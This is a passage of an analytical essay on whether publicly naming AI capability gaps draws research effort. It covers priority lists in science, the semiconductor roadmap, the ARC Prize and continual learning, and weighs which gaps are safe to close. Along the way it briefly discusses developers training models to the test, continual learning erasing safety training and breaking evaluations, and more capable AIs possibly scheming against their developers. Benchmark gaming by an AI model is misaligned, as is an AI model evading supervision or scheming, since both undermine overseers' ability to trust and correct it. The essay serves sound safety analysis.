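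Grant rules add to the problem. *Functional unknomics*, which presents a database of poorly understood genes, points out that applicants often have to justify a project with established research and preliminary data, which don't exist for a gene that nobody has studied.

Since 2014, NIH has tried to tackle several of these obstacles at once. Its programme on understudied proteins, which *TCRD and Pharos 2021* describes, ranks proteins by how much researchers know about them and has paid for data and for chemicals that make them easier to study. Yet *Informatic challenges and advances in illuminating the druggable proteome* reported in 2024 that a significant portion of two of the listed families was still understudied. This doesn't prove the programme failed, because researchers might have studied even fewer of these proteins without it.

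Richardson and colleagues describe one case in which a list led to a discovery. They built a tool that helps scientists find neglected genes, and an early version drew their attention to *Sfpq*, a gene that others had shown to be necessary for reading long genes. This led them to suspect that long genes become less active with age, which they confirmed in a paper in December 2022. A second group published the same finding in January 2023, and a third in March. The team might not have made the discovery without the tool, but the world probably learned of it only about a month sooner.

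They also suggest an experiment that would come close to measuring the effect of naming alone. Scientists who run large studies would choose at random which of their neglected genes to mention in the abstract. If the mentioned genes later attracted more research than the rest, naming would be the likely cause, since the two groups would not otherwise differ systematically.

### Priority lists for patients and for wildlife

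The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in partnerships to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. By 2020 it had supported more than 100 such lists. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 of the partnerships. None of them reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a listed question or dropped a project because it was not on a list.

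Researchers mostly used the lists to strengthen grant applications for studies they already wanted to do. Some charities worried about applicants who used a broadly worded priority to justify a favourite project that was only loosely related to it. But a few researchers said that a list had given them the confidence to keep applying, so the lists may have kept some projects from being abandoned.

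The lists had more influence when an organisation took responsibility for them. For example, eczema has a charity that could promote its list, while cellulitis, a skin infection, has none, and work on its list slowed. Charities could also fund research on a question, though some of their calls got a poor response because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. One funder worded its call so badly that nobody could write a proposal for it.

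Twenty interviews can't rule out an effect on researchers, especially since only three interviewees were researchers who had worked with an outside list. Staley and colleagues knew of no audit of how many listed questions had been funded.

Lists seem to work better when people write them for their own use. A network of children's emergency doctors in the UK and Ireland published its research priorities in 2015, and *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that large studies have since addressed most of them. The network based its own research agenda on the list, so it did not have to persuade outsiders to take up the problems.

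In 2008 a group of conservation scientists agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's wildlife, and published them for other researchers to use. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, reports that other papers had cited the list 229 times by July 2016, and that 70 of them had used it to justify research on a topic it included.

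Jucker and colleagues asked 222 conservationists how relevant each of 100 questions was, and counted review articles to estimate how much research each had received. The correlation between relevance and research was 0.29, so differences in relevance accounted for about 8% of the differences in the amount of research. They identified 21 questions as remaining gaps, because these were in the top half for relevance but the bottom half for research. If relevance and research had been unrelated, about 25 questions would have fallen into that group.

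The list as a whole might still have attracted extra research, but nobody can tell without a comparison group of similar questions that were not on it. The weak link between relevance and research may also have a cause other than the list, because respondents gave higher scores to the topics they knew best. A popular topic could therefore have seemed relevant because many people worked on it.

### A roadmap backed by an industry

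The semiconductor roadmap is the best example for people who think naming gaps speeds up technology. In November 1992 about 200 people from American companies, universities and government agencies met in Texas to work out what chip-makers would need over the next 15 years. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, report that the organisers made the results free to anyone in the world. One finding was that too little of the investment was going to areas such as chip design, testing and packaging. This helped persuade the board of SEMATECH, the industry's research consortium, to start work in those areas in 1993.

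Chip-makers had been introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH set out to cut this to two years, partly by using the roadmap to identify likely "showstoppers" and concentrate research on them. The next generation arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had predicted, and the two-year interval continued.

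That change is far larger than any found for a list of genes or conservation questions, but much more than a list contributed to it. SEMATECH started with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Companies worldwide were competing harder, and none could easily slow down while its rivals kept going. Congress had also given research consortia limited protection from antitrust law, so competitors could discuss their plans. Flamm and Spencer had reason to be proud of the result, since Flamm helped shape the policy as an official and Spencer ran SEMATECH.

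The roadmap itself probably contributed by coordinating this effort. A company that makes a better machine for printing circuits gains little if the light-sensitive chemicals it needs are three years away. When every supplier works to the same dates, each can invest with less risk that its part will arrive too early or too late. A list of gaps without dates or commitments offers much less coordination.

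Even the roadmap could not ensure that researchers found solutions on schedule. Its tables marked a need in red when nobody knew of a solution that a factory could use. Semiconductor Digest described the long-term tables in the 1999 edition as a "red-box" wall. One need was better insulation between a chip's wires, so that signals could travel faster. An experienced industry researcher complained in Semiconductor Digest that successive editions had set targets for insulating materials that were physically impossible to meet on schedule. The 2001 edition moved some requirements for printing circuits to earlier dates, but it had to relax the timetable for insulation, even though the whole industry knew about the gap, had a precise test for it and stood to make a great deal of money by closing it.

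### Why mathematicians take up listed problems

Mathematicians have followed public lists of problems for more than a century. *Open Problems Create Paradigms* argues that a well-stated problem attracts people by making clear what would count as a solution and why anyone should want one, and by giving newcomers somewhere to start. Once everybody knows that the problem is hard and important, whoever solves it will also gain status. The essay warns that this favours problems that are easy to explain, which may not be the most valuable ones.

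David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems offered status but no money. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, but it was already famous before Hilbert included it, so later interest in it is weak evidence that lists influence mathematicians. It is also unclear whether the money mattered much, since Grigori Perelman, who solved one of the seven, turned down the prize.

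A website now collects the hundreds of smaller problems that Paul Erdős left behind. They are a better test of whether naming a problem draws researchers to it, because many were obscure. They also became popular targets for AI systems in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about. AI systems have since solved some problems that were still open.

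The site made it easy to find a problem, try it and check the result. Someone with a subscription to a good model can attempt a dozen problems in an evening, and can sometimes have a computer check the proof. Testing the claim that agents can't learn a job over a year is harder, because someone has to run an experiment for months and decide what counts as learning. A list of missing capabilities will attract people similarly only if its entries come with quick, clear tests.

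### How much naming alone could do

We can use the figures for prizes to make a generous estimate of how much sooner a list might close a gap. Suppose that the prizes caused the whole effect that Jin and colleagues found, that a list would have the same effect, and that the extra research would build up steadily to 40% over ten years. If progress is proportional to effort, the 20-month gap from the previous section would close about 19 days sooner, because the extra effort would have reached only about 7% by then.

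If the full 40% arrived immediately, the same gap would close after 20 ÷ 1.4 = 14.3 months, nearly six months sooner. The speed of the response therefore matters as much as its eventual size. Academic fields grow slowly, as students finish their training and laboratories win grants, but a company can move fifty engineers to a new project within weeks if its managers are convinced.

A list alone probably has almost no effect on most established scientists. They would need a lot of money to change direction, and many have ignored understudied genes that their own experiments identified. A list is more likely to influence people who already work on something very similar, since they may need little encouragement and the list can help them justify the project. Students and other newcomers are also easier to influence because they have less to give up.

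A list may have its largest effect through the few people who decide what many others work on. The 1992 roadmap could change chip engineers' work without most of them reading it, because it had helped persuade SEMATECH's board. A list of missing capabilities that leads one reader in a thousand to change course will have a negligible effect if that reader is a typical scientist, but it could have a large effect if she runs a research programme.

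AI researchers may also need less money to change topics than the scientists Myers studied. In biomedicine, a piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for a different topic. An AI team that switches from vision to continual learning can keep its computers and much of its code.

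## Whether named gaps have drawn effort within AI

Benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare their systems, serve as a form of public agenda in AI. A benchmark on which every system does badly publicly identifies a gap and provides a way to measure it. If naming gaps changes what AI researchers work on, the effect should be easiest to see with these benchmarks.

### How benchmarks steer a field

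For decades, many machine-learning researchers tested their methods on free datasets from an archive at the University of California, Irvine. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argues that the archive drew too much effort into classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (predicting a number), at the expense of other problems. As early as 1992, a journal editor, Jaime Carbonell, complained that researchers were measuring accuracy on these datasets without regard to any larger task. The archive may have influenced what researchers worked on mainly because it was convenient.

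*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how the field uses datasets, says benchmarks play a critical role in orienting researchers' goals and describes growing criticism of a near-singular focus on scores. More recent figures suggest that researchers still rely heavily on shared points of comparison. *AgentExpt* (2025) analysed 108,825 AI papers, which used about three datasets each and compared their methods with about five older ones. In recent years, the rate at which papers reused established methods for comparison stayed above 70%.

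These figures show how strong the conventions are, but not whether a new benchmark can draw researchers to a topic they weren't already taking up. A dataset may be popular because its topic already was. The same collection contains 68,316 datasets, and the average one appeared in fewer than five papers, so most published tests probably change very little.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is openly intended to produce the effect that Sotala worried about. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a prize of over $1 million for solving them. Chollet wanted to steer the field back towards AGI and away from systems that mostly memorise, according to The Decoder's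 *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. The foundation that runs the contest, also called ARC Prize, aims to accelerate AGI and says its benchmarks guide researchers "towards the most important bottlenecks".

Money doesn't explain participation very well. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that a 2020 contest on the same puzzles offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The 2024 prize was more than fifty times as large but drew only 57% more teams, 1,430 in all. The number of teams hardly changed in 2025. In 2026 the foundation offered about twice as much as in 2024, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, counts 8,466 teams, nearly six times as many as in 2024. The number of research papers submitted to the contest rose from 90 to 708 in a year. The 2026 figures cover two competitions, and AI tools had made it much easier to write both code and papers,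 so the number of people seriously working on the problem probably grew less.

Some entrants already cared about the gap and found the puzzles a cheap way to study it. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde says he wants AI to learn from fewer examples and considers ARC a great benchmark for this. He trained a small model in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He might have worked on the same question without ARC, though perhaps more slowly, because he would have needed another test.

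The contest helped produce new methods. In 2024 the best entries used test-time training, in which a system continues to adjust its weights, using the examples it is given, before it answers. ARC Prize (2025) gave its top paper award, worth $50,000, to a network that repeatedly revises its own answer. The network has only 7 million weights, many thousands of times fewer than language models, and scored 45% on the original puzzles. Winners must publish their code, so any company can use their methods.

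### Scores on three versions

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as AI improved. The table mixes contest entries, which have to run on limited hardware, with commercial models, which don't.

| Version | Released | Leading scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: find a rule from a few examples | 2019 | About 20% in 2020, 53.5% in the 2024 contest, 97.5% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2: the same, with more steps of reasoning | March 2025 | 24% in the 2025 contest, 37.6% for a commercial model that year, 90.4% by July 2026 |
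| ARC-AGI-3: learn to win a game without instructions | March 2026 | 0.5% at launch, 30.2% in July, 99.9% in September |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the third version in spring 2026. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed the company's GPT-6.2 models at 100% in a setup that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes down, Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader.

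The scoring rule can make progress look sudden. ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the AI needed and squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many moves gets (1/2)² = 25%, so two models that both win every game could score 25% and 100%. But the bigger change seems to have been in whether models understood the games at all. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once the best models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people did, although the foundation had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it won.

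AI systems beat the second and third versions of ARC-AGI much faster than the first, but this is weak evidence that naming gaps has become more effective. Researchers had ARC-AGI-1 for five years, with prize money for much of that time, before they made much progress. According to the foundation, that progress came from reasoning models. These models also got much better at mathematics and programming, so companies had plenty of other reasons to build them.

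The third version was beaten quickly, which is slight evidence against the benchmark being the cause. Companies plan their largest models well before release, so a test launched on 25 March could influence only part of the work on a model that ARC Prize assessed on 3 September. But developers had some warning, because ARC Prize had already named exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals in its 2025 results as abilities the new games would test, and had put preview games online.

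Every developer could read about the gap, but few closed it. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October 2026, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November, even though it got 96.5% on the original puzzles. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.82% a month before Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic knew as much about the test when it built Haiku 5.5 as when it built Fable 5.2, so the difference between them probably has more to do with size and training than with knowledge of the gap.

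### What developers changed

The clearest sign that ARC Prize got companies' attention is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC scores during 2025 in the documents they publish with new models. A company that advertises a score has a reason to raise it, though it may advertise only scores that its other research has already improved.

OpenAI also disputed the test itself. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% in the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI reran the model with its own settings and announced that the model had overtaken a rival. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons needed a standard setup, but it later began reporting scores from both setups.

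ARC Prize has also published explanations of why models fail, which help developers more than naming a gap or providing a test for it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common faults found in a review of 160 recorded games. Models identified what a button did but not what it was for. They mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris. They also sometimes won a level by luck, then applied a wrong theory of the game to the next level.

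*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software, built by July, that addresses the first fault. The software makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan its moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model. In September, GPT-6 Astra was writing compact, code-like notes on the rules without such software.

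We would expect this order of events if publishing a weakness helps researchers fix it sooner, but the order would be the same if none of these people had read the foundation's analysis. Anyone who watched a few failed games could have seen that the models didn't understand the rules, and writing the rules as a program is an obvious thing for a programmer to try.

### Training to the test

Developers can work on raising a benchmark score without working on the missing capability it is meant to measure, so a list whose tests are easy to train for could waste their time.

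ARC Prize thinks that some of this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, use a program to discard the wrong answers, and train on the reasoning behind the rest. The foundation's best evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to green and magenta, matching numbers to colours as ARC does. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC material, but the foundation couldn't tell whether Google had intended this or how much it had helped.

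The third version makes this harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and work differently. The foundation hired researchers to write helper software with access to only three of the public games, then tested the software on the others. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The software contained tricks that suited some games, but the underlying model was no better at learning new games. For the same reason, independent teams' scores of nearly 100% on the public games are weak evidence of progress towards general agents.

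GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence, because the games were private and the settings weren't specific to them. The model could still have been trained on large numbers of similar games, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises a similar possibility about Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July. It says Anthropic hadn't explained the jump, names targeted data and training as plausible causes, and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains.

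Progress that comes from deliberate practice may still be real. A person who plays a hundred unfamiliar games may get better at unfamiliar games in general, and perhaps at using unfamiliar office software too. Researchers can check whether the same is true of a model by testing whether it has also improved at jobs that look nothing like the games.

### Continual learning before and after the lists

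Continual learning is a better test of whether naming a gap is enough to draw effort, because the best-known lists that include it offered no prize for achieving it. Specialists had named the gap, tested it and studied its causes for decades before anyone scored GPT-5 on continual learning. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in a simple neural network. In 2017 DeepMind published a method that reduces this forgetting by protecting the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

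In 2025 the lack of continual learning became a popular explanation for why capable models were not yet more useful. Dwarkesh Patel, who later interviewed Sutskever, argued in June that it was a huge problem because a model can't build up experience of a job as an employee does. In August, as Khoja and Hiscott recount, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing capability, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people wanted it in products. Dario Amodei discussed ways to achieve continual learning the same month.

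*A Definition of AGI* and Khoja and Hiscott's article came out in October, so they can't have started this work. Khoja and Hiscott wrote that the largest companies were already giving the problem substantial attention and resources. Academics were working on it too. A runner-up paper in the 2025 ARC Prize describes a lifelong memory for language models. The contest closed on 3 November, weeks after the definition appeared, so most of the work on the paper must have been done before then.

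The lists could still have added to a rise that had already begun. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the definition, welcomes it for putting the subject "back in the spotlight" after too many people had forgotten it. At least one reader therefore thought the list had raised the topic's profile, though the post doesn't show that anyone changed projects. A score of zero could also put people off. The same post concludes from the zero that nobody can predict when the gap will close, because there is no progress to measure.

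Even the growth of work on continual learning through 2026 is hard to measure, because people use the term for different things. The blog post doesn't count storing experiences as continual learning, so its definition would exclude many agent memory tools. ARC Prize also uses the term for carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next, which may take a few minutes. Some of the growth in a count of papers would come from researchers giving a fashionable name to work they were doing anyway, as some applicants in medicine did with patients' priorities.

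### Why timing can't settle it

Even a sharp rise in work on memory right after October 2025 would not show that the list caused it. By then, many people had used an assistant that forgot their instructions overnight. Customer complaints gave companies a reason to work on the problem, and researchers who noticed it had a reason to list it. A visible failure can lead to both the list and, soon after, the work, even if nobody doing the work has read the list.

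Suppose researchers published 100 papers a month on continual learning before the lists appeared and 160 a month a year later. If research on AI agents overall grew by 40% in that year, general growth accounts for 40 of the 60 extra papers. Now suppose papers on another gap, which experts considered equally important but no prominent list mentioned, rose by 55%. That leaves five extra papers a month that might be due to the lists. With only one gap for comparison, a difference that small could easily be chance, so a convincing study would need about two dozen listed gaps and as many unlisted ones.

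*A Definition of AGI* offers a rougher comparison that would take much less work. It named weaknesses in hearing and memory on the same day, and GPT-5 lost points for both. If being listed draws effort, work on hearing should have increased as well. If only work on memory increased, the more likely explanation is that companies already wanted to improve it, although the paper also emphasized memory much more. DeepMind's contest allows a similar comparison, because DeepMind named ten abilities but offered prizes for tests of only five.

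Companies' internal records would be more informative than papers, since much of the work is never published. The most useful records would be dated plans and budgets showing how many people and how much computing each gap had before and after a list appeared. OpenAI has already published how its computing shifted between models in August 2026, so a company could release similar figures by research topic without describing its methods. Citations of a list in grant applications or project proposals would be less useful, because an applicant may add the citation to a plan she made a year earlier, and an engineer who got an idea from a list has no reason to cite it in an internal memo.

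A version of the experiment that Richardson and colleagues suggested for neglected genes could most clearly test whether naming gaps draws effort. An organisation that knew of thirty little-noticed gaps could choose fifteen at random, publish them, and leave a sealed list of the rest with a third party. Two years later it could compare how much work each set had attracted. But if naming does speed up research, the experiment would already have sped up work on fifteen gaps before anyone knew the result.

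## Whether it matters which gaps are closed first

If naming a gap makes it close sooner, the effect on safety depends on which gap it is. Agents would be easier to supervise if they reported when they were unsure, but harder to supervise if they could pursue a plan for a month without help. An author could therefore withhold some entries, or write a list that draws effort towards abilities that make AI safer.

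### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed a general version of this strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies developed and perhaps which came first. He recommended what he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines and sensors and delaying biological weapons.

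Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies he wanted to promote. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks, such as those from self-replicating nanotechnology. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Someone who still accepts this argument might welcome the acceleration that Sotala feared. Most people who worry about lists would reply that the first very powerful AI is likely to be unsafe unless researchers get more time to prepare.

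Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for governments and research funders. Their example is clean energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. They say the approach requires someone who can foresee what a technology will do and someone who can change when it arrives relative to others. The technologies must also be separable, because nobody can change their order if every advance in a protective technology advances the dangerous one just as much.

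Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives a good example of failed foresight in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, so he published it, and American engineers later used it to build stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as it did with nuclear weapons. He expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are varied and hard to predict. This seriously limits the strategy here, because most of the abilities on these lists have many uses.

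### Which gaps make AI easier to supervise

The table applies these ideas to four common entries. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Gap | How closing it helps supervisors | How closing it lets AI do more alone | Likely effect of closing it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | They can check the answers the AI doubts | Users trust it with more work | Good |
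| Visual reasoning | AI monitors can check screens and video | Agents can use more software and machines | Roughly neutral |
| Long-horizon planning | They can review a plan before it starts | Agents need help less often | Bad |
| Continual learning | Their corrections last | Agents gain skills after testing | Depends on the method |

If an AI's uncertainty is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong, and its supervisor has time to check 100. Checking at random would find about five of the errors. If 40 of the errors are among the 100 invoices the agent is least confident about, checking those instead would find all 40.

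The benefit could disappear if the supervisor relaxes. If she gives the agent 10,000 invoices and still checks only 100, at least 400 of the 500 errors will get through, compared with 45 when she checked the smaller batch at random. This gap still seems a good one to publish. It is also fairly separate from general ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models even though it guesses far more often than Google's models when it doesn't know the answer.

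Better visual reasoning would let agents use software designed for human eyes, read building plans and guide robots. It would also help AI systems that check drawings or watch for accidents. It would increase the range of jobs an agent can do, but it wouldn't by itself let the agent work longer without supervision or keep changing after it has been tested. Companies are already closing this gap, so naming it probably makes little difference either way.

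Long-horizon planning is more worrying. OpenAI's staff often had to step in during its agents' longer tasks, which gave them chances to notice problems. An agent that plans well removes many of those chances. A supervisor could read its plan before it starts, but this helps only if she understands the plan and the agent follows it.

Agents also need to be able to plan in order to do AI research. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the research organisation Forethought considers automated AI research the most worrying capability, because it expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of it. Forethought proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Governments would offer grants and prizes for AI that forecasts events,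 analyses policies or finds agreements that benefit all sides. But a good policy adviser also needs to plan, and Forethought admits that third parties might be able to retrain permitted models to do forbidden things.

### Continual learning can close in safer and riskier ways

Continual learning could make supervision much better or much worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that repeats a mistake after its user has corrected it a hundred times. If the assistant could learn, one correction might be enough. But a model that can forget old skills while learning new ones could also forget its safety training, because its skills and safety training depend on the same weights.

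Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues explain the problem for testers more formally in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. A model that never changes responds to an input x with outputs drawn from a fixed distribution, p(· | x). The outputs of a system that learns also depend on its internal state, z, which changes with experience, so the distribution is p(· | z, x). Evaluators who test the system at release test only its starting state. If a million customers each train their own copy, there will be a million different states, nearly all of them untested.

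Changing one behavior in an AI system can unexpectedly change others. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that became more likely to mention goblins after its developers rewarded it for having a "Nerdy" personality. That case came from ordinary training and was harmless, but they expect similar side effects in systems that learn from users. For example, a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at protecting patients' privacy. An attacker could also steer a system with a series of chemistry questions that each look innocent.

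How dangerous continual learning is depends on where the system stores what it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much greater when the changes are unlimited and people can't read them, as is likely when a system rewrites its own weights. If an agent learns by editing written notes, people can read the notes, filter them and delete bad ones. The post favours text overall, although an agent could copy itself more easily if everything it had learned was in a few text files.

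The wording of an entry could therefore matter as much as the decision to include it. "Models can't update their weights from experience" points developers to the kind of learning that is hardest to supervise. "Agents can't keep readable notes accurate as facts change" describes a gap that would be safer to close, and Bronsdon's experiment already offers a way to test it. But developers will choose whatever works best, and notes may not be enough to make an agent really good at a job.

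An AI that learned as well as a person could also go well beyond human ability. If a thousand copies of it pooled what they learned, they would gain a thousand years of experience in one year. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a similar reason to expect that AIs able to learn as efficiently as top experts would soon become very superhuman, since they could train on far more data than anyone meets in a lifetime. The cost of computing might slow this down. Still, an author who sees continual learning as the last step to a human-level agent may underestimate what would follow.

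### A gap that safety researchers want to close

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) named and measured a gap in AI's conceptual reasoning because they wanted AI to improve at it sooner. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and from Anthropic, hope AI will help people work out how to govern and align more powerful systems. Much of this work involves arguments that no experiment or proof can settle. Models are usually worse at such problems because current training relies on clear feedback.

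The timing matters for a plan to hand safety research over to AI. Redwood Research wants the first AIs to take over this work to be only slightly more capable than they need to be, because it expects more powerful ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme against their developers. The plan becomes much more dangerous if AI gets good at philosophical and strategic questions only after it has become extremely powerful in general.

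The index combines three tests. In the main one, worth 60% of the score, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short statements of a position, and their ratings are compared with experts' ratings. Another 20% measures consistency, so a model loses points if it gives A and B together a higher probability than A alone. The last 20% comes from questions about decision theory, such as how to act when someone can predict your choice. Because experts' ratings vary, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on the arguments. The practical maximum for the index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

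Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, so ordinary progress was already closing this gap before the index came out. Closing it may also be impossible without helping developers of more dangerous AI, because someone choosing between two designs for a continual-learning system also has to judge ideas before any experiment can settle the matter. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of a textbook on AI safety, warns that safety research can unintentionally advance general AI capabilities. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, looked harmless, but companies later built reasoning models on the same idea.

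But the strategy doesn't require perfect separation. AI companies already spend so much on programming and research skills that a collection of philosophical arguments would probably improve those skills very little. It could do much more for an ability that companies have neglected. A new training technique is harder to confine to one ability, because any company can apply it to any subject. Safety researchers who want to improve one ability should therefore be more willing to share tests and examples of good reasoning than new training techniques.

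Even a favourable trade-off can leave some people worse off. Suppose that publishing such a test brings forward AI that can do good safety research by three months, and AI that can automate its own development by one month. Safety researchers get two more months of AI help before the dangerous stage, but legislators, whose work AI speeds up much less, have one month less to prepare.

### Whether anyone can steer technology

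Some people think these plans are futile because nobody controls the order of inventions. Sandberg discusses the technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows unless research effectively stops. The American government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because people could copy the code too easily. International bans on blinding laser weapons and national bans on human cloning have been more successful, partly because few people want either technology.

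Sandberg found that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and a single authority can make and enforce the decision. Training a leading AI model requires large, visible data centres, but many people want such models, and no single authority governs all the companies that could build them.

Another obstacle is the Collingridge dilemma. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, explains that people know little about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. An author deciding which gaps to list is at the early stage, when mistakes about which ones are safe to close are most likely.

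Supporters can reply that they only want to change the order, and that people have sometimes managed this. Sandberg cites solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of the original price (0.8¹⁰). People who bought expensive early panels therefore helped to bring forward the cheap ones. The Collingridge dilemma is also weaker for some gaps than for others. Researchers can already see that continual learning will make tests at release less reliable, because an agent that learns continually will, by definition, keep changing after release.

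Solar power had decades of investment behind it, which a list of gaps doesn't provide. Lists of neglected genes and of patients' priorities had little visible effect on what most researchers did, so a list of safe gaps may not have much effect either. An author who expects a list of safe gaps to steer research should also expect a list of dangerous ones to do harm. An author who thinks listing gaps has no effect can publish both lists without worrying, but shouldn't count the safe one as safety work.

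### A day now for half a day later

Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* offers a different reason not to worry about timing. He argued in 2023 that speeding up agents might do no net harm, because progress would be slower later, making up much of the lost time when people needed it more. His argument relies on an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. If companies spent billions of dollars on larger language models but only millions on turning them into agents, many easy improvements would be left over. When agents became profitable, companies would make those improvements quickly, and already powerful models would suddenly become more dangerous. If developers made some of the improvements earlier, fewer would be left for that period, so progress would be slower then.

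Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, so powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner overall. People would have one day less of the early period, when AI was fairly weak, and half a day more of the later period, when it was strong.

He thought a later day was worth about twice as much as an earlier one, because researchers could study failures in systems much like the ones they feared and many more people would be working on the problem. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can already do. In 2023 he thought an extra day for policy work was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value to double several more times.

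If r is the number of days returned and w is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect is r × w − 1. With Christiano's guesses of r = 0.5 and w = 2, the net effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the harm and the benefit cancel. He was sympathetic to estimates of r from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the net effect in days at their present value.

| Days returned (r) | A later day is worth the same | Worth twice as much | Worth four times as much |
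|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At Christiano's weight of two, the effect of speeding up agents changes from a loss to a gain near the middle of his range for r. If every value of r from 0 to 0.9 is equally likely, the average is 0.45, and the expected result is a loss of a tenth of a day. If later days are worth no more than present ones, speeding up agents is always harmful. These numbers therefore support being unsure whether it is harmful, which is how Christiano used them. He strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way of making AI safer.

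The value of r could also be negative. Some people argue that early success attracts money and talent, so a day gained now leads to further gains later. If each day gained now meant losing another quarter of a day later, and later days counted double, the total loss would be 1.5 days. Christiano thought theory and the previous ten years of AI both suggested the opposite, but admitted the issue was not completely straightforward.

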